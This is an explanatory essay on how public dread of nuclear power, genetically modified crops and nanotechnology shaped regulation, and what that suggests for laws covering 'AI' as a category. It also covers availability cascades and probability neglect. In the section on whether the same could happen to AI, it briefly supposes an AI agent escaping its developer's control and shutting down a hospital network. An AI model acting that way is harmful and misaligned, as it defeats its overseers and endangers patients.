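The estimated cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out comes from a working paper that the economists later revised for a journal, so the exact amount is provisional. It also depends on the monetary value assigned to a death and on Germany's decision to keep burning coal. Closing reactors out of fear would have cost much less if the government had closed coal plants first. Fukushima accounts for only part of the cost, because Germany had decided on a phase-out a decade earlier and the accident mainly led the government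 to reverse an extension of the reactors' operating lives.

The Fukushima accident in Japan gave Germans a reason to check their own reactors for overlooked hazards, but a much weaker reason to close them while coal plants kept running. A large tsunami was never a serious threat to most German plants. But people could dismiss Chernobyl as a Soviet failure, while Fukushima showed that operators and regulators in a rich democracy could also miss a critical weakness.

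### What the name adds

An American experiment tried to separate the effect of nuclear power's name from the effect of its risks. Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019), in *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, asked 1,226 people to choose a mix of energy sources that would cut carbon dioxide emissions. Everyone saw figures on each source's risks, including the number of deaths in the worst accident on record, according to Dove and Clark, in *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Use*. Only half the participants saw the names of the sources, such as solar, natural gas and nuclear.

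People who saw the technologies' names gave nuclear power a share of the electricity supply 6.6 percentage points smaller than people who did not. Abdulla and colleagues calculate that dread leads people to choose 40% less nuclear power in 2050 than they otherwise would. If both figures describe the same choice, the share fell from about 16.5% to about 10%.

The name clearly mattered, but besides dread it may have brought to mind waste, weapons or expensive construction projects, which figures about deaths leave out. People who remembered officials playing down an accident might also have doubted the figures once they knew the technology was nuclear. The choices were hypothetical, so nobody had to live near the reactors or pay the bills.

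Doctors once removed the word "nuclear" from the name of a harmless technology, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which uses a strong magnetic field and radio waves to make pictures of the inside of the body. Scientists called the underlying process nuclear magnetic resonance because it involves the nuclei of atoms, but it does not involve radioactivity. *MRIs and the Perception of Risk* dates the new name to the late 1970s and attributes it to the negative connotations of "nuclear". By the mid-1980s doctors had largely dropped the old name.

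MRI has flourished since it was renamed, but that doesn't prove the new name was necessary. The scans are so useful that patients might have accepted them anyway. Nuclear medicine, which does put radioactive substances into the body, kept its name and still has patients. But the people who renamed MRI expected patients to judge the scanner by the word "nuclear", which they associated with bombs. The new name took one safe technology out of a feared category, whereas Trump's order on "Super Intelligence" renamed the whole category and left loan software and rogue machines in it together.

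### Distrust of operators and regulators

Better information often failed to reassure people about nuclear power, which suggests that misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they worried. Weart reports in a separate article that Taiwan's government launched an expensive campaign in 1989 to win support for a new reactor. Surveys showed that if the campaign had any effect, it made people more worried.

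Slovic blames the stigma on a loss of trust, and denies that the public was ignorant or irrational. People had good reasons for distrust. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both built bombs and promoted reactors, earned a reputation for secrecy and arrogance. Serious contamination was discovered at weapons plants such as Hanford and Fernald, and in 1989 the Department of Energy agreed to pay $73 million to Fernald's neighbors. The same department was planning to bury the country's high-level waste in Nevada. Nevadans who distrusted the department were lumping the waste repository together with the weapons plants, but this was reasonable because the same managers would be in charge.

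People may also have disagreed with experts about values. According to the physicist Robert Goble, physicists in one survey were significantly more likely than the public to agree that society may impose a very small risk on people without their consent. He raised the possibility that the public was right. Gregory, Flynn and Slovic similarly call stigma a "rational social response" to fear, distrust and unfair risks, and they recommend giving communities more say over dangerous facilities.

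This defense explains why people resisted a waste site better than it explains why they preferred coal. People who distrust an operator have reason to demand inspections or a veto, but their distrust doesn't make coal's air pollution less deadly. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation. Wilson observed that the industry had published most of its information by 1960 and held more public hearings than there had been for earlier technologies, which gave opponents more opportunities to attack it.

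### Does stigma last?

Slovic warned in 1994 that the public wouldn't easily regain trust in nuclear power without radical changes in how society manages risk. He argued that trust takes years to build and that a single failure can destroy it. An accountant who embezzles once loses a client's trust, and the many times the accountant was honest do little to restore it.

Support has nevertheless recovered somewhat. Nuclear News' *America's voting public shows inertia on climate change* (2024) reports that Americans were significantly more likely to call nuclear power a good way to generate electricity in 2024 than in 2013, and that no other energy source gained support over that period. The comparison overstates the trend a little, because 2013 was only two years after Fukushima. People may also support nuclear power because they want cleaner electricity, without trusting its operators any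 more than before. Still, the stigma has proved weaker than Slovic feared, although the recovery has been slow, coming 45 years after Three Mile Island. Plants that companies canceled in the 1980s don't come back when opinion improves. The National Academies consider public acceptance necessary but insufficient for new reactors, which also need lower costs and good regulation.

### Could the same happen to AI?

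AI shares some of the features that stigmatized nuclear power, including involuntary exposure and doubts about the people in charge. The clearest difference is that people use AI directly in their daily lives. Most people know nuclear power only from the news and films, because electricity from a reactor works the same in their homes as electricity from coal. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff argued at a workshop that how people encounter nuclear energy shapes their opinion of its risks, according to the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022). People who use a chatbot every week can compare frightening stories about AI with their own experience.

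That experience probably protects chatbots more than it protects other AI, since the conversations in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment did little to ease fear of speculative uses. Most people will also never operate the software that decides their benefits, because officials do that, and the people affected notice it mainly when something goes wrong.

The benefits of some AI products are also easier to see than those of nuclear power. People in the early surveys thought nuclear power had extremely low benefits, though it now generates about a fifth of American electricity. Someone who gets help with a letter from a chatbot sees the benefit at once. But welfare software saves the agency money while claimants suffer from its errors, and a data center can serve customers around the world while its neighbors put up with the noise. These uses are more likely than chatbots to attract stigma because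 their harms are much more unevenly distributed.

Whether one accident would count against all AI probably depends on the kind of accident. So far, AI failures haven't had the signal value of a reactor accident. Chatbot mistakes are so common that people learn little from another one, and self-driving taxi services kept growing after a rival lost its license. But if an AI agent escaped its developer's control and shut down a hospital network, people would take it as a sign of worse to come. They would be right to worry about similar agents built on the same model, but they might also turn against software that reads mammograms, which can't escape control in that way. If lawmakers wrote that reaction into rules for "AI" as a category, the rules could remain in force after the fear faded.

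## Genetically modified food and nanotechnology: when law fixes the category

A law written for a broad category can last much longer than the worry behind it. The European Union has regulated genetically modified (GM) organisms as a category since 1990, and it took until June 2026 to adopt a law that will treat some gene-edited crops like ordinary plants. Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials a few billionths of a meter across, raised similar fears in the early 2000s but never acquired a comparable law or stigma.

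### Regulating the process or the product

Under process-based regulation, a plant needs approval if its breeders used a certain technique, such as genetic engineering. Under product-based regulation, it needs approval if it has certain traits, whatever technique produced them. Suppose two companies develop oilseed rape that survives the same weedkiller. One inserts a gene from a bacterium, and the other treats seeds with a chemical that causes mutations and selects a plant that tolerates the weedkiller. Farmers would spray both crops, and weeds could become resistant in both fields. A process-based law on genetic engineering would cover only the first plant, while a product-based law would cover both or neither.

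The EU defined the category by the process used to make the organism. According to the law firm Sidley (2018), its 2001 directive applies to organisms whose genetic material has been changed in a way that doesn't occur naturally through mating or recombination. Developers of these organisms must assess the risks, run field tests, label their products, keep records that let officials trace them, and monitor them after release.

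The United States set out to regulate engineered products rather than the process of engineering them, and in 1986 the White House published a framework that left biotechnology to existing agencies under existing laws. But the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) had power only over plant pests, so its 1987 rules covered an engineered plant if the plant, the source of the new gene or the carrier that delivered it was a pest. Many developers used a plant-infecting bacterium as the carrier, which brought their crops under the rules however harmless the new trait was. In 2020 the department adopted rules based on the plant's properties, but a federal court struck them down in December 2024 and the old rules returned (USDA, *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act*, 2026).

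Few countries use a pure version of either approach. Eckerstorfer, Engelhard and colleagues (2019), in *Plants Developed by New Genetic Modification Techniques*, compared the rules of the EU and nine countries and found that process-based systems had product-based features and vice versa. They judged neither approach superior in general and thought the criteria and exceptions mattered more. Experts also disagree about how to classify some countries. Eckerstorfer and colleagues class Argentina and Australia as process-based, while *An Outlook on Global Regulatory Landscape for Genome-Edited Crops* lists both as product-based.

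Product-based rules also distort breeders' choices. Canada checks plants with novel traits, whatever method breeders used. According to *Optimising the governance of genetic technologies*, by the Regulatory Horizons Council, a British advisory body, critics complain that this encourages breeders to make plants less novel to avoid the checks.

### Europe after mad cow disease

British ministers spent years assuring people that beef was safe despite bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. In March 1996 they announced a probable link between BSE and a fatal human brain disease. Later that year, American GM soybeans began arriving in Europe, mixed with ordinary soybeans and unlabeled.

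BSE had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but the same kinds of officials were now vouching for GM food. People who remembered the assurances about beef had reason to doubt the new ones, though not to think that GM soybeans caused disease. Still, a clearly labeled GM tomato paste, cheaper than its rivals, sold well in two of the big British supermarket chains from 1996. Press coverage then became much more hostile. In 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats, and newspapers campaigned against "Frankenstein foods". The Royal Society, Britain's science academy, judged the rat study flawed in 1999, but that year the big supermarkets were already removing GM ingredients from their own brands.

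The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. Five governments, including France and Italy, declared in 1999 that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and tracing. The EU adopted these rules in a 2001 directive and two 2003 laws. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the freeze had caused undue delay.

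In 1990, six years before the BSE announcement, the EU defined GM products as a category by the process used to make them, so public panic did not create the category. The public also drew distinctions that the definition didn't. In Eurobarometer surveys in the 1990s, Europeans were much more willing to support genetic engineering for medicines than for food, and people with diabetes were injecting insulin made by GM microbes. Public anger more likely made the existing category stricter and harder to change.

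### The 2018 ruling

The next dispute concerned mutagenesis, which changes an organism's genes without inserting foreign DNA. Breeders have long used radiation or chemicals to do this at random, while gene editing tools such as CRISPR make the change at a chosen place. Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, and eight other groups challenged a French rule that exempted all mutagenesis from the directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs).

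In July 2018 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled that the EU's GMO directive covers gene-edited organisms but exempts organisms made by older methods with a long safety record. The judges reasoned that the risks of the new methods "might prove to be similar" to those of inserting foreign genes, because editing can produce the same effects and can create new varieties far faster than random mutagenesis (*Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs*, 2018).

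The speed argument rests on a real difference, but speed affects how many new plants reach the fields, not how dangerous each one is. The safety-record argument is better because breeders had decades of experience with random mutation and almost none with editing. The judges were also interpreting a text lawmakers had written 11 years before scientists described CRISPR.

The Swedish plant scientist Stefan Jansson had grown a gene-edited cabbage two years before the ruling. "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO", he said afterwards (EU Law Analysis, 2018). He wondered whether he had to remove it.

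### The law in late 2026

The European Commission concluded in 2021 that the GMO laws weren't fit for plants made by certain new genomic techniques, the official term for methods such as gene editing. One reason was that no laboratory test can distinguish an edited plant from a naturally mutated one with the same DNA sequence, so inspectors can't enforce a rule that depends on how breeders made the plant.

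The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products*, adopted on June 17, 2026, divides such plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, with limits on the size and number of genetic changes. Once officials confirm that a plant qualifies, the law treats it largely like a conventional one. All other plants fall into Category 2 and still need authorization, labels and tracing, although their risk assessment is more flexible.

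According to the European Commission, the law entered into force on July 16 but applies only from July 17, 2028. The old GMO rules cover these plants until then, so Jansson's cabbage would still count as a GMO in December 2026.

| Plant | EU rules until July 2028 | EU rules afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Random mutant from radiation or chemicals | Exempt from GMO rules | Exempt from GMO rules |
| Gene-edited, with a few small changes | GMO rules | Like a conventional plant, once officials verify it |
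| Gene-edited to tolerate a weedkiller | GMO rules | Adapted GMO rules |
| Bred conventionally to tolerate a weedkiller | Outside GMO rules | Outside GMO rules |
| Contains a gene from a species it can't cross with | GMO rules | GMO rules |

A European Parliament press release, repeated in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, described the reform as a shift toward regulating plants by their final genetics rather than how breeders made them. That is only half true, because the technique still determines which plants the law examines. The law keeps weedkiller-tolerant plants out of category 1 because they can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying. According to its preamble, this can happen "regardless of the breeding technique", yet the restriction applies only to plants made with the new techniques.

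The reform also leaves much of the old category unchanged. It creates no route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*). According to the law's preamble, this is because scientists know less about them.

Opponents want the courts to undo even this much. GMWatch, a campaign site against GM food, reports in *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* that Slovakia has sued in the Court of Justice, and that a German organic seed association and others have sued in the EU's General Court. In England, a judge ruled against ministers over the gene-editing rules written after Brexit, and the parties were due back in court in November 2026 to argue about the remedy, according to Case (2026), in *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing*.

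### What lumping cost

The broad category covered some products that pose little danger. In 2017 Finnish officials had orange petunias withdrawn from sale after a scientist noticed that the plants, which gardeners had been buying for years, carried a maize gene. American rules that start from genetic engineering also cover such products. Ball Horticultural Company needed a formal decision before it could freely sell a marigold with red petals. ISAAA's *USDA APHIS Deregulates Genetically Engineered Marigold With Red Flowers* (2026) reported the decision in October.

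Approvals were also scarce. The only GM crop that EU farmers have grown on any scale is an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. The law may not be the main reason so little is grown. GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* attributes the near absence of GM crops to opposition from consumers and the market. If that is right, a looser law alone wouldn't have led farmers to grow much more, because supermarkets would still have refused to sell it. European farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soybeans, and shops don't have to label the meat or milk as GM.

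The burden on small developers is easier to explain, because the cost of approval hardly depends on how much seed a developer will sell. The consultancy Phillips McDougall estimated in 2011, for an industry group, that bringing one GM trait to market cost $136 million, of which about $35 million went on satisfying regulators. The area a developer must sell seed for, just to recover that second sum, is:

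area = cost of approval / extra profit per hectare

At an extra profit of $20 per hectare, a developer would need to sell enough seed for 1.75 million hectares to recover the cost. American farmers plant over 30 million hectares of soybeans a year, so a soybean developer could do this quickly. They plant only about 120,000 hectares of lettuce, so a lettuce developer would need almost 15 years, even if every grower bought the seed. The industry had an interest in a high estimate, but even a third of that cost would discourage a university from improving a minor vegetable.

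*Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants*, a 2023 review, argues that rules comparable to those for conventional breeding would let more public and private developers take part. A public college in New York did get a chestnut tree that tolerates a fungal blight approved in the United States. It petitioned in 2020, and ISAAA's *USDA APHIS Deregulates Engineered American Chestnut for Blight Tolerance* (2026) reported the approval in September 2026. The developers caused some of the delay themselves by mixing up two lines of the tree.

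### Was the category a mistake?

In the 1980s nobody had much experience with engineered crops, and the method used to make a plant was an easy sign that it might have unexpected traits. The method also affects what ends up in the plant. Eckerstorfer and colleagues note that editing tools can change DNA in unintended places and that growing whole plants from single cells can introduce other changes. Gould, Amasino and colleagues (2022), who criticize process-based rules in *Toward product-based regulation of crops*, thought that separating engineered from conventional crops had once made some sense but was no longer fit for purpose.

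The defense weakens as evidence builds up. In the model of rational learning that Biswas and colleagues describe, regulators whose estimate *p* of the harmful share is worth *n* observations should lower it, after *m* harmless crops, to:

(*n* × *p*) / (*n* + *m*)

Suppose regulators start with a 10% estimate that a new engineered crop is harmful, and give that estimate the weight of 10 observations. After 90 harmless crops, the estimate falls to 1%. If a harmful crop would do $500 million of damage and an assessment would always catch it, the assessment is worth $50 million at first, more than the $35 million it costs, but only $5 million after the 90 crops. USDA wrote in May 2026 that decades of evaluations had revealed no materially different set of risks in engineered plants and microorganisms.

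This calculation also lumps crops together, because it treats each one as evidence about all the others. Most GM crops that farmers grow either tolerate weedkillers or resist insects, so their record provides limited reassurance about a plant that makes a drug. It provides more reassurance about the technique, which is what a process-based law singles out. Switching to product-based rules would not have to mean weaker rules. *Scientific mistakes from the agri-food biotech critics* argues that lawmakers could make tests as strict as they like, provided the tests target foreseeable risks such as allergies or toxicity.

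Consumers also had objections that no safety test can answer. Some didn't want a few companies to own seed patents, and some wanted to choose food produced in a way they approved of. ARGE Gentechnik-frei's *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), from the Austrian GM-free food industry, complains that the new law drops labeling, tracing and consumer choice for category 1 products. The complaint is largely correct about shoppers, since the food needs no GMO label. But seed for category 1 plants must be labeled, a public database will list the plants, and organic farmers may not use them.

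A safety category is a clumsy way to meet these objections. Objections to seed patents call for a rule about patents, and the 2026 law requires developers to disclose theirs. People who want a choice need a label, which doesn't require a multimillion-dollar risk assessment. The old law combined labels, tracing and safety checks, so reforming one threatened the others. Kuzma (2018) warned in *Regulating Gene Edited Crops* that advocates of the new crops were making choices likely to set off another round of controversy, and the lawsuits suggest the warning was sound.

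### Nanotechnology: the stigma that didn't come

In the early 2000s, many researchers and officials expected nanotechnology to face the same kind of public opposition as GM food. It was new, invisible and poorly understood, and companies were putting it in skin products. It also had a catastrophe scenario, "gray goo", in which tiny self-copying machines consume the planet. The engineer Eric Drexler described the idea in 1986, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* used a similar one in 2002. The campaign organization ETC Group called for a moratorium.

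The public was calmer about nanotechnology. In Cobb and Macoubrie's survey of about 1,500 Americans, *Public perceptions about nanotechnology* (2004), 40% expected the benefits to exceed the risks and 22% expected the reverse. More than 80% had heard little or nothing about the subject. *Anticipating the perceived risk of nanotechnologies* (2009), by Satterfield, Kandlikar and colleagues, combined 22 surveys and found that people who saw greater benefits outnumbered those who saw greater risks by three to one, though about 44% were unsure. Unfamiliarity wasn't strongly linked to aversion, which fits Slovic's early finding that people can find a hazard strange without thinking it very risky.

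Opinions can change quickly when people know almost nothing about a subject. In *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), Kahan, Braman and colleagues gave balanced information about nanotechnology to some of about 1,850 Americans. The information made people who generally favored commerce and industry more positive and people suspicious of both more negative. So the favorable averages alone couldn't guarantee that nanotechnology would avoid stigma. No boycott or approval freeze on the scale of the GM case followed, which is stronger evidence that it did.

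The most common explanation is that nanotechnology offered shoppers visible benefits, such as clear sunscreen and stain-resistant trousers, while the first GM crops mostly helped farmers and seed companies. Nanotechnology also didn't follow closely after a scandal like BSE, and it had no serious accident of its own. In 2006, about 100 Germans reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, which might have led the public to see nanotechnology as dangerous. Investigators found that the spray contained no nanoparticles, and the alarm faded.

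Opponents of nanotechnology also had less to target, because the EU added provisions to existing product laws instead of writing a general directive with its own approval system. Cosmetics makers, for example, must mark nanomaterials in the list of ingredients. This approach probably helped people see sunscreen, computer chips and medicines as separate issues, but the cause may run the other way. Lawmakers may have been able to proceed product by product because voters were calm.

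### What follows for a law about "AI"

Lawmakers tend to write broad categories early, when they know the technique but not yet the products. They then exempt whatever is already familiar, as the EU did with random mutagenesis, and attach one set of duties to the rest. The duties do more damage than the definition itself. A broad definition of "AI" is fairly harmless if it only determines which systems an agency may examine, but if it determines which systems need approval, even a program that sorts photographs might need it.

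Laws can be slow to change even when the legislature agrees that they are out of date. The EU took almost eight years after the 2018 ruling to adopt new rules for some gene-edited plants, and those rules will not apply until ten years after it. By the time they were adopted, organic growers and GM-free brands had built businesses around the old category and had good reason to defend it. A law about AI could create groups with a similar interest in keeping its definition, such as firms that sell compliance certificates or incumbents that can afford them. Setting a date for the definition to be reviewed, or for the duties to lapse, would make legislators reconsider the law before those groups became too strong.

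The first step has already happened with AI, since American law defines it broadly and Trump's order gave the whole category a new name that suggests its most frightening member. Unlike with nanotechnology, the public also knows the word and has strong feelings about it. But no major government has made every AI product wait for approval, and nothing like the GM freeze has happened. The EU's AI Act defines AI broadly but ties many of its duties to how people use a system.

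Regulators needn't make the same choice between process and product for all AI. Officials can test welfare software by its results, such as how many claims it wrongly rejects and whose, and they should test a payroll program that nobody calls AI the same way. But nobody can list in advance everything a new general-purpose model will be able to do, so how its developer built it may be the best available warning of risk, as the use of genetic engineering was in the 1980s. Regulators would need to update that warning as they gained experience.

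Gene editing also showed that a definition based on technique is hard to enforce when the result doesn't reveal which technique was used. Inspectors can't tell an edited plant from a natural mutant with identical DNA. Similarly, someone refused a loan usually can't tell whether a machine-learning model or a simple formula made the decision. If only machine learning counts as AI, a bank can switch to a formula, or describe its software as statistics, and go on refusing the same people.

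## How public worry reaches policy, and when it distorts priorities

Public fear has shaped many laws on risk, though it did not create the EU's category of GM organisms. A worry usually passes through several stages before it becomes law. It begins as concern, which has little effect on politicians until the issue also becomes salient. News stories and campaigns can raise its salience by giving people a case to be angry about. Legislators then choose what to regulate, and agencies decide how much money and staff to put into enforcement.

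The difference between concern and salience matters to politicians. Suppose 70% of a senator's voters want stricter rules on AI, but only 6%, the figure in a June 2026 poll, count AI among their two most important issues. If that 6% hold the same views as everyone else, about 4% of voters both want stricter rules and care enough to vote on them. The other 66% who want stricter rules will probably vote on something else, so the senator can ignore their views on AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that elites and institutions have more influence on policy than the public does when salience is low.

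Lumping AI risks together probably matters most when legislators choose which risk to address. A voter who says AI worries her hasn't said which risk she means. A legislator could respond with a ban on fake sexual images, a licensing requirement for the largest models or audits of hiring software, and claim public support for any of them. The vaguer the worry, the more lobbyists and the staff who draft the bill decide which risk it addresses.

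### How a fear feeds on itself

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, argue that this shortcut can start a chain reaction, which they call an availability cascade. When people voice a fear, others find the danger easier to imagine, and some of them repeat the fear, which makes the danger seem more plausible to the next person.

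Some people join a cascade because they assume the others know more than they do, which is sensible for someone with little information. Others keep their doubts to themselves because they don't want to seem callous. Either way, a thousand people who heard the same story provide no more evidence than one of them. Most people who shared Jacob Coxon's warning, for example, had no knowledge of their own to add, but the Anthropic safety researchers who backed him did, so their support counted as evidence.

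Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. A chemical company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of waste between 1942 and 1953, then sold the land to the local school board for $1. A school and more than 200 houses were later built there. The canal overflowed in 1976 after heavy rain, and the local press reported that residents feared for their health. Tests found low levels of cancer-causing chemicals in basements, but in early 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said they were not a threat.

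Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, went door to door organizing protests. In August 1978 the state health commissioner declared an emergency and proposed moving pregnant women and children under two. The proposal alarmed the people who would have to stay, and Gibbs demanded to know what the waste would do to everyone else. The governor, who was running for re-election, soon agreed to move 239 families.

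In May 1980 the *New York Times* reported on its front page a leaked study of chromosome damage among Love Canal residents, which scientists later discredited. That month residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Jimmy Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Polls found that 80% of Americans wanted prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean them up. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

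Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody had proved the waste at Love Canal posed a significant risk, and they cite follow-up studies by state and federal health agencies that found no abnormal trends. This doesn't show that the site was safe. They were writing in 1999, and their source for several of those studies was a booklet about unfounded health scares. The EPA was already drafting a hazardous waste law before the site became national news, so the idea didn't come from the cascade, but they think the publicity was crucial to getting the law passed.

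They also accept that campaigns like Gibbs's often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. A cascade explains why a law passed when it did, but it is not evidence of whether the law was a mistake, which depends on how dangerous the waste was.

### When likelihood stops mattering

A cascade makes a danger seem more likely, but people who feel strongly about a danger may pay little attention to how likely it is. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, describes an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee in which people said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a short, painful electric shock. The table shows the median answers.

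| Chance of the bad outcome | Paid to avoid losing $20 | Paid to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, but people offered about $7.

In an experiment, Sunstein asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. For some the risk was one in a million, and for others it was one in 100,000. Half of them also read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. Without that description, the tenfold increase in risk raised the average amount from $71 to $194 (173%). With it, the average rose from $133 to $241 (81%).

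These figures fit Sunstein's theory, but the difference between the two increases wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence that emotion makes people neglect probability. It is better evidence that people respond too little to probability in general, since neither group came close to paying ten times as much to remove ten times the risk. Some students, though, may have offered less because they didn't have $700 to spare. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) later reported that payments to remove a vividly described cancer risk didn't change when the probability was ten times higher.

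People can also neglect probability by treating a small risk as zero. In a study that Sunstein cites, 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt if the chance of being killed was 0.00000025 per trip. But three trips a day for 50 years is 54,750 trips, which brings the total risk to about 1.4%, or one in 73. People could make the same mistake about software that decides benefit claims, because an error rate that looks negligible to one claimant can harm thousands when the software handles millions of claims.

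The theory applies less clearly to fear of losing control of AI. The people in these experiments knew the exact probability and gave it too little weight, whereas nobody knows the probability that AI will escape human control. Sunstein says that when people can't assign probabilities, they might do well to concentrate on the worst case. A voter who does that with superintelligence isn't clearly making a mistake, though it would be a mistake with software whose error rate officials have measured.

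### The EPA's experts and the public

The best-known evidence that public worry distorts policy comes from EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987). For that report, a task force of about 75 EPA managers and experts compared 31 environmental problems by their risks of cancer, other illness, ecological damage and harm to welfare, such as damage to materials. In an article published by EPA the same year, task force member Frederick Allen compared their rankings with polls from 1984 to 1986. The table shows some of the largest differences.

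| Problem | EPA task force | Public's rank out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium to low | 1st |
| Chemical plant accidents | Medium to low | 3rd |
| Pesticides in food | High to medium | 7th |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | 10th |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | 11th |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare, low for health | 15th |

The EPA's priorities and legal powers matched the public's ranking of risks better than the experts'. According to the agency's *Reducing Risk* (1990), a review by outside scientists and other specialists, this happened because the public took its concerns to Congress, Congress passed a law about each problem, and the EPA carried out those laws with the money it was given. Each EPA office looked after its own laws, and few officials compared one problem with another.

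The public's lack of worry about some problems may have done as much harm as its alarm about others. Allen thought people ranked global warming low because its effects lay in the future and it had many causes and no obvious culprit. Errors by loan and benefits software are easy to overlook for similar reasons.

The EPA's rankings have weaknesses too. The task force relied on incomplete data and its members' own judgment. It also counted only the risks left after existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the agency was already spending heavily on it. If inspections had cut deaths from chemical leaks from 500 a year to 20, the task force would have counted only the 20. If the agency then cut inspections, the other 480 deaths a year might return. The task force didn't estimate how much harm the next dollar would prevent, which is a better guide to spending.

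The match between the public's ranking and the agency's priorities also doesn't prove that public worry shaped those priorities. People may worry about waste sites partly because officials keep announcing new ones. At Love Canal, the state health commissioner published a report with "time bomb" in its title.

### The price of a year of life

Another way to look for distorted priorities is to compare what safety measures cost for each year of life they save. Tammy Tengs, John Graham and colleagues did this for 587 American measures in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995). The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for toxic substance control, which is almost 150 times the medical figure.

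In a follow-up study, Tengs and Graham looked at 185 measures that cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. According to Tengs's summary for the think tank NCPA, the same money could have saved 1,230,000 years if spent on the most cost-effective measures. Tengs found no relationship between how cost-effective a measure was and how widely people used it. Screening Black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, but doctors screened only 80% of them. A rule on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved and was in full force.

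Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found that 79 of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up study had never taken effect. The EPA had rejected or never proposed most of them. Tengs and Graham apparently still treated at least 59 of them as partly in use, so they proposed redirecting some money that nobody was spending. Tengs replied that experts had told the researchers that some companies took such measures voluntarily. Heinzerling thought this implausible, because a company that paid for expensive pollution controls would get little of the benefit.

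Heinzerling also objected that the researchers counted only lives saved, ignoring other benefits of environmental rules, and that counting years of life involves a contested moral choice, because it values saving a child far more than saving a 75-year-old. Graham, who oversaw the White House's review of federal regulations from 2001 to 2006, defended weighing costs against benefits. In *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics*, he reports from his experience there that such analysis also helped protect life-saving rules, especially in a pro-business administration.

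Heinzerling's criticism greatly weakens the claim that the government was wasting money on toxic chemicals. Officials often rejected the most expensive controls because of their cost, which suggests they were already weighing costs against benefits. But her criticism doesn't undercut the finding that many people weren't getting cheap medical measures. Neither study tested whether public fear caused the pattern, and a lack of doctors or insurance could explain the missing sickle cell tests just as well.

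### The case for following the public

Slovic argues that experts and the public have rival kinds of rationality. Experts mostly count deaths, while ordinary people also ask whether those exposed agreed to the risk, whether they can control it, and whether some people bear it while others get the benefit. Sunstein quotes Slovic's conclusion that each side "must respect the insights and intelligence of the other".

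The strongest form of the argument is that treating all deaths as equal is a moral judgment, and that experts have no special authority to make it for everyone else. Suppose ten people a year die climbing mountains, and ten die because a factory secretly pollutes a town's water. A government that put more effort into the second problem would be making a moral judgment, not an arithmetical mistake, because the townspeople never agreed to the risk and the factory's owners kept the profit.

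People sometimes have good reason to distrust official estimates, as the neighbors of America's nuclear weapons plants did. Experts also have biases, as Sunstein admits. Some evidence suggests that scientists' conclusions depend partly on who employs them.

The democratic argument is that the people who pay for protection and bear the risks should decide which risks to reduce first. William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the EPA, said that the country had chosen to share such decisions with the public and was unlikely to turn back. Allen left open whether a government should spend where it would prevent the most harm or on the problems that upset people most, and noted that fear itself harms the people who feel it.

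Sunstein accepts that governments should care about unfair and painful risks. But he thinks many disagreements between experts and the public come from factual mistakes and probability neglect (paying too little attention to how likely a harm is), not from different values. Fear of shark attacks is an example, since very few swimmers would say it reflects their moral values.

Public worry sometimes reflects values that justify giving a harm extra weight, and sometimes a mistaken belief about how likely the harm is. One way to tell which is to give people the figures and see whether they still want the rule. Abdulla and colleagues did something similar with nuclear power and found that not knowing the death toll couldn't fully explain people's reluctance to choose it.

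Slovic's argument is especially strong for welfare software. An analyst who counted only expected deaths would have missed most of what was wrong with Australia's robodebt program. The argument is weaker support for a rule that lawmakers apply to all AI because people fear superintelligence, since people have different moral objections to an unfair benefits decision and an escaped machine.

### Building a campaign on lumping

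Gallup's October poll suggests that AI was not among American voters' top priorities in late 2026, despite widespread concern about it. In that poll, 6% named AI as a top issue, but they answered before Coxon's resignation, so the share may have grown since.

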